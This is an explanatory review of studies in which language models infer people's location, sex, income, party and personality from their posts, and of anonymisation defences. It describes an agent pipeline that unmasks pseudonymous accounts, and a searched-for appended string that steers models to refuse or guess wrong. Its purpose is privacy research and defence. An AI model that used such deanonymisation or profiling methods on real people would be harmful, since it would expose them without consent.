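In an appendix, Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tweets from a 2018 competition, using genders supplied by the organisers rather than guessed by readers. The set had 100 tweets per person and equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 identified the gender of 90.2 percent of 1,900 people correctly, while the competition's best program, which was trained for the task, scored 82.2 percent on a comparable set. GPT-4 did less well on the tweets than on Reddit comments, where it scored 97.8 percent. This is to be expected because the tweet test includes people who reveal little about themselves, though the two platforms also differ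 in other ways.

### Invented users

Staab and colleagues did not release the real comments because they reveal personal information. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute for other researchers to use, called SynthPAI. GPT-4 made up 300 people, giving each a writing style and a value for each of the same eight attributes. Language models then wrote comments as these people in 103 threads, with instructions to hint at their backgrounds without stating them. A person reviewed all 7,823 comments and corrected the labels GPT-4 had proposed.

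The SynthPAI team knew the profile behind every comment, so they could check the human reader's labels, which nobody could do with the original data. The labels matched the profiles 83 percent of the time. The labels in the 2023 study may be more accurate, since it dropped the uncertain ones, but they probably contain errors too. The SynthPAI team then deleted every label that did not match the profile. This ensures that the remaining labels are correct, but it also removes cases with misleading clues, which would also occur when a model profiles real people.

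GPT-4 was right on 76 percent of the SynthPAI labels. The models ranked in the same order as on the real comments but scored about 10 percentage points lower. For each attribute, GPT-4's accuracy was within nine points of its accuracy on the real comments, except for relationship status, where it fell from 92 to 79 percent.

In a test of SynthPAI's realism, 40 people read single comments and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 51.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. They judged 79 percent of the synthetic comments to be human, and 83 percent of the real ones. So a single synthetic comment looks real, but its clues to the writer's traits may still differ from those that people leave. SynthPAI's comments are a language model's imitations of people such as a middle-aged plumber from Toronto, and the clues in them may be unusually easy for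 a similar model to detect. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the synthetic users have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users.

SynthPAI is useful for comparing models or defences on the same data, since everyone can use it without risking anyone's privacy. But it is weak evidence of how much a real person's comments reveal about them.

### Newer tests and the differences between attributes

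Some datasets label Reddit users with traits that the users have disclosed themselves. RedDust, described in *SPARC* (2026), labels more than 300,000 users based on sentences in which they state facts such as their job or age. *GraphProfiler* used PANDORA, whose labels come from flair, a short tag that users display beside their names. *GraphProfiler* selected 208 people with stable age and sex labels and removed the comments that stated either fact directly, which left 93,591 comments, or about 450 per person.

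*GraphProfiler* tested several ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer traits from people's Reddit comment histories. Putting a person's whole history into one prompt, as Staab and colleagues had done, gave the right age or sex 94.8 percent of the time for the 143 people whom every method could handle. *GraphProfiler*'s own method, which first turns the comments into a network of linked facts, was right 85.3 percent of the time for the same people, but it also worked for people whose histories were too long for the other methods.

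This is better evidence for age and sex than the 2023 study, because everyone in the test had a label, whether or not a reader could have guessed it. It still has weaknesses. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and people who display their age and sex may also write about them more freely than others.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on invented social-media users. The models did well on occupation, but on a scale from 0 to 100, none reached 6 for income. Their average score for age was 7 when they had only text and 44 when they also saw the users' pictures. GPT-4 had scored 78 percent on age in a 2023 test, and models have not become worse since then, so the posts in the 2025 test probably contained few clues to age. The 2023 test had left out everyone whose comments contained no such clues.

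Sex is usually the easiest attribute to guess, partly because a coin toss is right half the time. Location can be nearly as easy when people write about local matters. Income is hard, and a correct guess may depend little on anything specific to the person. In another part of their study, Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the incomes of New York residents born abroad from census data on their area, job, marital status, citizenship and sex. It did almost as well as a program trained on about 100,000 census records. A model can therefore guess nurses' incomes fairly well from what nurses typically earn, but it will be wrong about a nurse who has inherited money or works two days a week.

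### Why hiding names is not enough

Anonymisation software removes certain kinds of words, such as names, places, dates and amounts of money, so it can miss clues like "hook turn". Staab and colleagues ran all the Reddit comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft, set to remove even doubtful cases, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86 to about 55 percent. The tool worked best on the easiest labels, where people had stated the fact. Accuracy on those fell from 85 to 44 percent, compared with a fall from 78 to 64 percent at the middle level of difficulty. Writers are unlikely to do much better by removing clues by hand, since the 240 Americans surveyed for *Beyond PII* predicted such inferences only a little better than chance.

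Adversarial anonymisation uses language models to find and remove subtle clues about a writer. One model guesses the writer's attributes and explains which words gave them away, another rewrites those words, and the two repeat the process. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this and other methods with its own, IntentAnony, which first works out what the writer wants to achieve, then removes only the clues that don't serve that purpose. For example, if a new father in Leeds asks for advice about sleep, the mention of the baby has to stay, but the mention of Leeds can be removed.

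The table shows the share of attributes that a model still guessed correctly and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the meaning was preserved. The first data set contains Reddit-style question-and-answer examples, and the second is SynthPAI.

| Method | Guessed correctly, questions and answers | Meaning kept | Guessed correctly, SynthPAI | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% | 1.00 | 61% | 1.00 |
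| Blanking out names, places and the like | 41% | 0.79 | 50% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 61% | 0.94 | 58% | 0.85 |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 37% | 0.83 | 33% | 0.85 |
| IntentAnony | 35% | 0.96 | 41% | 0.98 |

Paraphrasing alone hides almost nothing, because the clues are mostly in what people say rather than how they say it. Blanking out words removes some information but makes the text hard to read, with a readability score of 0.37 on the first data set and 0.29 on the second. The two model-driven methods remove more information and leave the text easier to read. On SynthPAI, Shen and colleagues' method kept more of the meaning than adversarial anonymisation, but it also left more private information that could be guessed.

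The averages combine attributes with very different results. In the questions and answers, IntentAnony cut correct guesses of location from 59 to 10 percent, but correct guesses of sex fell only from 89 to 73 percent, and those of income did not fall (74 percent before, 75 after). When an attribute has only a few possible values, a model can often guess right without any clue in the text, and rewriting the text cannot prevent that.

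Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, therefore tried to stop the model from answering. They first rewrote the text, guided by a model's reasoning and the words it attends to most, and then added a short string to the end. A search program found this string by trial and error, replacing a few pieces at a time and keeping whatever made the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal. For models that still answered, the program looked for a string that led to a wrong guess. On open models, accuracy fell from about 50 percent to below 5 percent.

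The search needs the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, so Yan and colleagues could use only the rewriting for closed models such as GPT-4o. Even when a model refuses, any clues that survived the rewriting remain in the text. An investigator who noticed the odd string could delete it and ask again, or read the comment themselves.

Deleting a user's most revealing comments gives only limited protection. People with long histories mention the same facts in many places. *GraphProfiler* traced each guess to the comments that supported it, typically about 3 percent of a PANDORA user's history. For 30 users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, the researchers deleted those comments and ran the system again. It was still right 73 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they deleted the same number of comments at random.

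### From details to a name

Each detail about a writer excludes most other people, and a few details together may leave only one. By one estimate, postcode area, date of birth and sex uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. In outline, a model summarised what someone's posts stated or implied about them, searched for people who fitted the summary, compared the most likely matches with the posts, and either named one or declined to answer.

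A system that is allowed to decline to answer can raise its precision (the share of its answers that are right) by declining more often, but this lowers its recall (the share of people it identifies).

Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each user's activity and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, a recall of 67 percent at 90 percent precision. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

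In a larger test without web search, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. It found 45 percent of these people at 99 percent precision. An older method, which compares fixed facts such as city and job title, found 0.1 percent.

On Reddit, the results depended on how much people had written. One test divided each user's comments into two periods, a year apart, and treated them as two accounts. The system matched about a third of the users at 99 percent precision. Another test matched users between a general film forum and more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90 percent precision, the system matched 3 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

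An identification is easier to check than a personality score, because there is seldom a record of someone's traits to compare the score with. An account belongs to a particular person, and if that person has linked it to a LinkedIn page, the link shows whether the identification is right. An investigator can also check a suspected name against details not used in the search, such as a former employer or a conference visit. Each detail that fits makes coincidence less likely.

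But researchers cannot always check a model's guesses against known answers. Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists. The researchers compared the interviews with public profiles and judged nine of the names correct, but they could not be certain.

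Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn has little reason to hide other details. The researchers expect precision to hold up better, but it depends on how many of the people searched for have an account in the pool. In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account among the 89,000. At 45 percent recall and 99 percent precision, 1,000 searches give about 451 right answers and five wrong ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 people had an account there, the system would find about 45 of them, and the same five wrong answers would lower precision to about 90 percent. Precision would fall further if the system made more mistakes when the right account was missing.

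The newest models can sometimes identify a writer without any search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single new Reddit comment and asked who had written it, with no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31 percent of comments. It was right 69 percent of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same subreddit over the past year, but almost never for unfamiliar users. The model has evidently learned prolific users' writing styles and topics from earlier posts in its training data. Someone who has the username can find everything else the person has posted under it, even though it is not a legal name.

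This ability makes it harder to repeat the 2023 study with current models. Staab and colleagues checked for memorisation by testing whether a model could continue a comment word for word. That check would miss a model that recognises the writer and has memorised from other posts that this person is a 34-year-old teacher in Leeds. As in Wang and Song's experiment with celebrities' names, the answer would be correct but would not come from the text. Desai and colleagues found that a model's answer when asked how well it knows a username predicts whether it will recognise that person's writing, so researchers could use this question to exclude familiar writers from their tests.

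## Party alignment guessed from forum posts

Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess eight facts about people, but political views were not among them. Many people argue about politics openly, which leaves a model little to infer. It is harder to tell which party someone favours from what they write about films, cars or their health. An earlier model had used Facebook Likes to separate Democrats from Republicans fairly well (an AUC of 0.85), but it needed training on thousands of labelled users. In March 2026, researchers reported how well two general-purpose language models could guess party alignment from forum posts without training for the task.

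The researchers used two forums. On Debate.org, pairs of members argued for and against a proposition, and members could state their party on their profiles. The researchers took the 1,776 who named the Republican Party and the 1,735 who named the Democratic Party. Reddit profiles have no such field, so the researchers inferred party from behaviour. They sampled 1,000 people whose comments in r/Conservative had, on average, more upvotes than downvotes, and treated them as Republicans. They chose 1,000 Democrats in the same way from r/democrats. They then collected up to 100 recent comments per person from outside these two communities.

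Each text was everything a person wrote in one debate, or all their collected comments in one subreddit. The researchers sorted the texts into 23 topics and treated everything outside "Politics" as non-political. They used two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. For each text, they asked the model whether the writer's position was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, without offering "neither" as an option, and had it rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

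### Pooling guesses across a person's texts

A single text may say nothing about politics, but most people in the study had written several. The researchers combined the guesses about each person in three ways. Suppose an invented Reddit user has written in five subreddits, and the model gives these answers:

| Text | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for an old pickup truck | Republican | 3 |
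| A question about fly fishing | Republican | 2 |
| A recipe for smoked brisket | Republican | 2 |
| A complaint about the price of insulin | Democratic | 4 |
| A review of a pop concert | Democratic | 2 |

A majority vote counts each guess once. Three of the five are Republican, so the verdict is Republican with 60 percent of the vote. Confidence weighting weights each guess by its confidence score. The Republican guesses add up to 7 and the Democratic ones to 6, so the verdict is still Republican, but with only 54 percent. The maximum-confidence method keeps only the guesses with the highest confidence score for that person. Here that leaves the guess from the insulin complaint, so the verdict is Democratic.

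The last method discards most of the texts. For non-political Reddit writing, GPT-4o's judgment of a person used an average of 2.4 texts out of 21.

### How often the guesses were right

GPT-4o guessed party alignment from single non-political Reddit texts with a macro F1 of 0.606, where random guessing would score about 0.5. When the researchers pooled each person's texts, the score rose to 0.799. The two parties were equally common in the sample, so this score means the model was right about roughly four people in five.

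The researchers also compared the language models with ordinary classifiers trained on labelled texts from the same forum. They tested on a fifth of the data at a time, apparently splitting it by text. That would leave fewer texts to pool for each person and explain why the scores for people are lower in this comparison.

| Macro F1 | Debate.org, political | Debate.org, other | Reddit, political | Reddit, other |
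|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier, single texts | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.659 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single texts | 0.681 | 0.595 | 0.670 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o, single texts | 0.711 | 0.619 | 0.776 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o, people, majority vote | 0.727 | 0.632 | 0.776 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o, people, confidence-weighted | 0.737 | 0.650 | 0.783 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4o, people, maximum confidence | 0.737 | 0.649 | 0.786 | 0.689 |

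GPT-4o did better than every trained classifier, though its small lead on single non-political Debate.org texts could be due to chance. Llama barely beat guessing on single non-political Reddit texts and did worse than the best trained classifier. Even when classifying people rather than single texts, Llama beat the best trained classifier only with the maximum-confidence method (0.640 against 0.619).

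GPT-4o guessed party alignment better from some non-political Debate.org topics than from others. It did better on topics whose language was closer to that of the political debates (a correlation of 0.57 across 22 topics) and on topics that shared more participants with those debates (0.63). The two explanations are hard to separate, since people who argue about politics also use political vocabulary when they discuss other topics.

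### Confidence, and the words behind it

The model's stated confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. For each word, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts on a topic that contained it. In every topic, the model was more often right about texts containing high-confidence words. When the researchers pooled the model's guesses, weighting them by confidence instead of counting votes raised the score on non-political Reddit text from 0.642 to 0.693, but on political text only from 0.776 to 0.783. Most posts about cooking or cars probably carry no political signal, and weighting by confidence gave those posts less influence.

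The confidence score is therefore good for ranking guesses, but it is not a probability. The prompt did not tie a score of 4 to any particular chance of being right. Someone who wanted to act only on guesses that were likely to be right would have to measure how often guesses with each score were correct among the people they meant to judge.

Words linked to low-confidence guesses were mostly the ordinary vocabulary of a topic, such as "penny" in economics, "foods" in health and "car" in cars. Words linked to high-confidence guesses included "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats used some of these much more often than Republicans did, including "Taylor Swift" and the electric-car brand "Rivian". Both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so the model must have drawn on what people wrote about them. The method shows only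 which words appeared in texts with high-confidence guesses, and does not establish that any one word led to a guess.

The list also suggests that much of the "non-political" text was fairly political. An argument about abortion counted as non-political if its author had filed it under health. On Reddit, GPT-4o sorted the subreddits by their descriptions, and it put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/AskLibertarians under philosophy and r/climateskeptics under science, so all three counted as non-political. The researchers tried to correct for this by training another classifier to flag political texts, which they then removed. On the half of the Reddit users kept for this test, GPT-4o then scored 0.578 for single texts and 0.722 for people. Some signal therefore remained after filtering, but the filter was unreliable on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.673, and must have missed many political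 texts. It is still unclear how well a person's party alignment can be guessed from posts about baking alone.

### Who was in the sample

The sample was split evenly between the parties, which makes the results easy to read but is unlike most settings where people would use such a model. Before sampling, the researchers had 18,015 suitable users from r/democrats and 5,085 from r/Conservative. A model that correctly classified 80 percent of each group would identify 4,068 Republicans but also mislabel 3,603 Democrats as Republicans.

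All 3,511 people in the study favoured one of the two parties. They make up 8 percent of the 42,906 debaters in the Debate.org data. If 40 of every 100 writers favoured neither party, a model that was right about 80 percent of the other 60 would label all 100 but be right about only 48. In principle, low confidence could indicate that a writer is independent, but the researchers did not test this, and an independent with firm views on abortion might well get a confident label.

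To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two partisan communities and guessed which side each writer was on. They were right 85 percent of the time on average. Popular comments in r/Conservative therefore usually sound conservative, but their writers may not be Republicans, since a libertarian who dislikes the party could easily collect upvotes there. Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022), in *Classification without (Proper) Representation*, point out that researchers have often grouped together Reddit users who signal their affiliation in different ways, from declaring it to taking part in a community.

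Because labels and texts came from the same site, the model may also have relied on community habits, such as jokes and quarrels that regulars of r/democrats carry into other subreddits. The Debate.org labels are less prone to this problem because members stated their own party. Scores for non-political writing were lower there, which may be due to the different labels, the far smaller number of texts per member, or both. However, Debate.org's debates and profiles had been public for years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them, including members' stated parties.

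A sociologist studying when electric cars became a partisan subject can average over thousands of writers, so errors about individuals matter less than they would in decisions about particular people. European law also gives data about political opinions special protection.

### Why leaving out the middle raises accuracy

People who state a party on a debating site, or win approval in a partisan forum, are probably further from the political centre than most. Any model will look better when tested on them than on a more typical sample.

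Suppose political views follow a bell curve from left to right, and a model's scores correlate with them at 0.4. Using the scores to classify people as left or right of centre will give the correct answer about 63 percent of the time. Most of the errors concern people near the middle, where a small error in the score can put someone on the wrong side. If everyone within one standard deviation of the centre is excluded, which removes about two thirds of the population, the same scores give the correct answer about 74 percent of the time. The correlation also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.57, because the remaining people differ more from one another while the model's errors are as large as before.

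In real data, accuracy falls more steeply toward the political centre. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) surveyed Americans who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, then downloaded up to 3,200 of each person's tweets. For comparison, they collected Twitter users who followed four well-known politicians from one side and none of the four chosen from the other, a common method of finding subjects in earlier research. They trained and tested a separate classifier for each pair of groups, using clusters of related words.

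| Groups to tell apart | AUC | Political terms, share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of conservative or liberal politicians | 0.891 | 2.6% and 3.0% |
| Very conservative or very liberal | 0.785 | 0.8% and 0.8% |
| Conservative or liberal | 0.662 | 0.6% and 0.5% |
| Moderately conservative or moderately liberal | 0.581 | 0.4% and 0.5% |

The last column shows a second reason for the high scores. People at both ends of the scale write about politics more than people in the middle, and those who follow politicians write about it more than three times as much as even the very liberal and very conservative. A sample of committed partisans therefore contains both clearer views and more evidence of them. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used a model to place people on the full seven-point scale, it was right 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for always choosing the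 most common answer.

In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) found that methods with reported accuracies above 90 percent had been tested on politicians and people who declared a party. They built a third group from ordinary users who mentioned politics without declaring a side. Out of 10,000 randomly chosen users, only 262 met their conditions, which included writing enough for a human reader to work out a party. A standard classifier was right about 65 percent of the time on those 262, and a classifier trained on politicians did worse than chance on the same users.

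GPT-4o needs no training set, so an unrepresentative sample is a problem only in testing. The forum study's 0.799 is an estimate for committed partisans who write a lot, and it belongs near the top of the table above.

### Surveys, other countries and newer models

Tests that included moderates and took their labels from surveys have given much weaker results. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, the Twitter names of 1,384 people, most of them outside the United States, who had answered a survey in 2018. The models could look up the accounts and had to label each person liberal, moderate or conservative. "Moderate" covered everyone who had not chosen "strongly" liberal or conservative in the survey. The models guessed politics less accurately than the other three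 traits tested. GPT-4o was right more than half the time, though significantly less often for conservatives, and o3 was right less than half the time. Since three of the survey's five answers counted as moderate, a model that called everyone moderate might have done as well.

It is also unclear how much the models used the accounts' posts. Alizadeh and colleagues had set up dummy accounts of their own, and Twitter suspended some of them, leaving only a name and picture visible. The models guessed the politics of the suspended accounts about as well as those of the others.

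*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) compared a model's guesses with the votes that 212 people in India reported for the 2024 general election. Llama-3.3-70B guessed from each person's ChatGPT messages, and its weighted F1, which counts larger classes more heavily, was 0.52, the lowest of the six traits tested. The researchers had removed messages that declared traits such as age or religion, but their filter did not look for political statements, so the model may even have read some of those. It did worse with the same people's Google searches (0.46) and YouTube viewing (0.29).

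The task is harder still in Australia, which has more than two parties. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guess among five party preferences from the Facebook advertisements that 891 volunteers had seen. Advertisements are much weaker evidence than a person's own writing. The model was right 42 percent of the time, but its macro F1 was only 0.26, against 0.16 for random guesses made in proportion to the parties' national shares. It evidently did well on the larger groups and poorly on the others.

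Newer models were not clearly better at guessing party. On 100 short browsing sessions, GPT-5 named the right party 25 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31 times, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash 32 times. Six human judges averaged 25. With so few sessions, differences of this size could be due to chance, and a stronger model might gain more from long posts than from a handful of advertisements.

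## Personality guessed from Facebook posts without training

Researchers needed questionnaires from tens of thousands of people to train the Facebook personality models. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) tested how closely a chatbot could match those models' accuracy without such training. They sampled 1,000 adults from the myPersonality volunteers who had answered the full 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each person's latest 200 updates in batches of 20 and rated each batch from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. Peters and Matz repeated the whole process to get three runs and averaged the ratings.

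GPT-4's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.31 on average, ranging from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.27. GPT-4 came fairly close to the trained model from Park and colleagues, which had averaged 0.38 on other volunteers from the same app. At a correlation of 0.31, the model's scores and the questionnaire scores put two people in the same order about 60 percent of the time, slightly less often than at 0.38. Twenty updates, or roughly 340 words, were enough for much of the accuracy.

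Facebook friends had rated 68 of the users on a short questionnaire. GPT-4's scores correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.28 on average, and the friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.30. Peters and Matz conclude that ChatGPT is about as accurate as a human observer, but 68 people are too few to establish that. In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.30 for a single trait is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.50. On conscientiousness, GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly with the friends' ratings than either did with self-reports. People may misjudge their own conscientiousness, or the model's scores may reflect the same mistaken ideas about conscientious people that the friends hold.

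### Errors about women and men

Peters and Matz report that the models made smaller errors for women and for younger people on several traits, but the scores correlated with self-reports about equally well among women and among men.

On the questionnaire, women scored slightly higher than men on agreeableness and clearly higher on neuroticism. GPT-4 rated women far higher on agreeableness, somewhat higher on extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and no differently on neuroticism. Converted from the published test statistics, the agreeableness gap is about 0.15 standard deviations on the questionnaire and 0.9 in GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 therefore exaggerated the sex difference in agreeableness about sixfold and missed the one in neuroticism. A halo effect may explain part of this, since GPT-4 rated women higher on four traits that most people consider desirable, but the study did not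 test for one.

Suppose a company selects the most agreeable tenth of a pool with equal numbers of men and women. If the scores follow bell curves, women would make up about 57 percent of those selected using the questionnaire and about 84 percent of those selected using GPT-4's scores.

The evidence on age is weaker. GPT-3.5 made larger errors on openness and conscientiousness, and smaller ones on agreeableness, for older users, but GPT-4 showed no such differences. "Older" here means the older half of a sample with an average age of 24.

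### Thin texts and misplaced confidence

A chatbot will rate almost any text, so a warning would help when the text contains too little information to judge. Piastra and Catellani (2025) looked for such a warning in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*. They asked GPT-4o to score each trait from −0.5 to +0.5 and, in some runs, to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. The texts were essays by 2,347 psychology students, who wrote whatever came to mind for 20 minutes, and tweets by 294 people, most of whom supplied 100 each.

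GPT-4o's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.24 to 0.28 on the essays. Piastra and Catellani compare this with two reviews of earlier computer methods, which found correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 and 0.29 to 0.40. On the tweets, the correlation was 0.26 for neuroticism and 0.20 for conscientiousness, but only 0.13 for extraversion, 0.09 for agreeableness and −0.04 for openness.

The confidence scores did not reflect these differences. On the tweets, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 0.8 for extraversion and openness, the two traits on which its scores were almost uncorrelated with self-reports in that run. Its confidence was 0.70 for neuroticism, where it did best. On the essays, confidence mostly rose with the trait score, and the high-confidence scores were numerically less accurate than the rest.

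Piastra and Catellani then gave the model fewer and fewer tweets per person. The correlations fell toward zero. The model's confidence also fell, but it stayed fairly high even where the correlation was almost zero. Someone who pastes in a handful of tweets would therefore get five precise-looking numbers with little warning that they are nearly useless.

GPT-4o's confidence was much more useful for guessing party alignment than for guessing personality, possibly because a post about brisket clearly has no political cue, while almost any text gives some impression of the writer's personality, accurate or not.

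Newer models still have this problem. *AI YOU Town* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The error was 0.33 on student essays from the same collection and 0.11 on Reddit posts. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the error on the essays rose slightly to 0.35.

### Ten runs, two years and two models

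*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested whether models gave similar ratings on repeated runs and on posts from different years, and compared two companies' models. Peters and Matz had tested repeated runs but not posts from different years. In spring 2018, 1,214 Italian adults gave the researchers access to two years of their Facebook activity and filled in the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which has two items per trait. About three quarters were women, and a similar share were aged 18 to 25. They averaged 35 entries in the year before the questionnaire and 59 in the year before that.

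Marengo and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one year of each person's Facebook posts, with dates, descriptions of shared content and numbers of Likes, and asked for five trait ratings from 1 to 7. The prompt described each trait with adjectives, such as "talkative" for high extraversion and "reserved" for low. They sent every prompt ten times to each model, with no memory between runs, for a total of 48,560 requests.

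The table shows how well the ratings agreed with one another and with the questionnaire. The first two columns of figures give the intraclass correlation between single runs on posts from the latest year. This correlation would be 1 if every run produced the same ratings. The remaining columns use averages of the ten runs and adjust for sex and age, so guessing a user's sex or age did not improve a model's results there.

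| Trait | Gemini, run to run | GPT-4o, run to run | Year to year, both models averaged | Gemini with GPT-4o, two years averaged | With self-report, everything averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
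| Openness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Agreeableness shows most clearly that a model's ratings can be consistent without matching how people see themselves. Both models rated it more consistently than any other trait, and Gemini gave nearly identical ratings every time. Yet the combined scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with how agreeable people considered themselves. A program that scored agreeableness by counting exclamation marks would also give the same answer on every run, whether or not agreeable people use more of them.

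Averaging repeated runs removes the random part of a model's answers. If single runs have a reliability of r, the average of k runs has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

GPT-4o's lowest consistency was 0.64, for conscientiousness in the earlier year. For the average of ten runs, the formula gives 0.95, which matches what the study found. But averaging improves validity only slightly. GPT-4o's ten-run average for conscientiousness in the latest year correlated with self-report at 0.14, and a single run would probably have reached about 0.12. A hundred more runs would barely raise the correlation, because the remaining disagreement with self-report isn't random noise in the model.

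Agreement between Gemini and GPT-4o is only slightly better evidence. Marengo and colleagues take it as a sign that both models detect signals relevant to personality. They may, but both also learned from large amounts of human writing and could share its stereotypes. If both associate swearing with disagreeableness, they will agree about everyone who swears. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, such agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

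The year-to-year correlations are more informative, because the models were given different posts each year. The average of the two models' scores correlated across years at 0.44 to 0.60, so the scores reflect something lasting about how people use Facebook. Marengo and colleagues see this as support for the theory that personality is stable. But things that aren't personality traits, such as a steady job, lifelong support for a football club or a habit of sharing petitions, would also make the scores stable.

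Personality scores guessed from the earlier year's posts matched the questionnaire about as well as scores guessed from posts in the year just before it. If the models had mainly picked up passing moods, the scores from the later posts should have matched better. But the earlier year had more posts, which may have made up for the longer gap before the questionnaire.

All the correlations with self-report in the table are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve in a sample of 1,214. Marengo and colleagues call the agreement "small" in one place and "moderate" in another, but "small" is more accurate. The model's scores and the questionnaire would rank two people in the same order about 54 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.13, and about 57 percent at 0.23.

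Peters and Matz had expected language models to do better on newer posts than on theirs, which dated from 2012 or earlier. The correlations were lower for the newer Italian posts, but this doesn't show that the date made no difference, because the Italians also posted less, wrote in another language and answered a much shorter questionnaire. Richer material seems to help, since *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* notes that studies of longer conversations, such as interviews, have reported better results than studies of social media.

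### Correcting for an unreliable questionnaire

Two items can't measure a trait precisely, so some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaire. Psychologists have a standard correction for this:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the questionnaire)

Marengo and colleagues estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the items for one trait are more closely related. Alpha was 0.70 for extraversion, 0.56 for conscientiousness, 0.53 for neuroticism, 0.42 for openness and 0.32 for agreeableness. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.14 for agreeableness means dividing it by the square root of 0.32, which is 0.57, to get about 0.25. Marengo and colleagues report 0.24, presumably because they rounded later. The correction makes much less difference for extraversion, raising the correlation from 0.23 to 0.27.

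| Trait | Observed r | Alpha | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The study's abstract gives only the corrected correlations with self-reports, 0.18 to 0.31, and doesn't say they are corrected, so someone who reads only the abstract will think the models did better than they did. The correction also moves openness above extraversion and agreeableness above conscientiousness, only because the questionnaire measured openness and agreeableness less consistently.

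The corrected figure estimates how closely the same model scores would track a questionnaire with no random error. The highest corrected correlation is still 0.31, so the short questionnaire is not the only reason the raw correlations are low. The corrected correlations average 0.25, which is below the uncorrected 0.31 that GPT-4 reached in the study by Peters and Matz, so the short questionnaire cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies either.

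But the correction doesn't improve the model. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* summarises Muchinsky's warnings that it doesn't change a measure's quality or predictive power, and that corrected and uncorrected correlations are not directly comparable. The corrected 0.31 for openness, for instance, should not be compared directly with the raw 0.43 from Park and colleagues. The formula also assumes that the questionnaire's errors are random. If people consistently flatter themselves, their answers may be very reliable, but the correction will not remove this bias.

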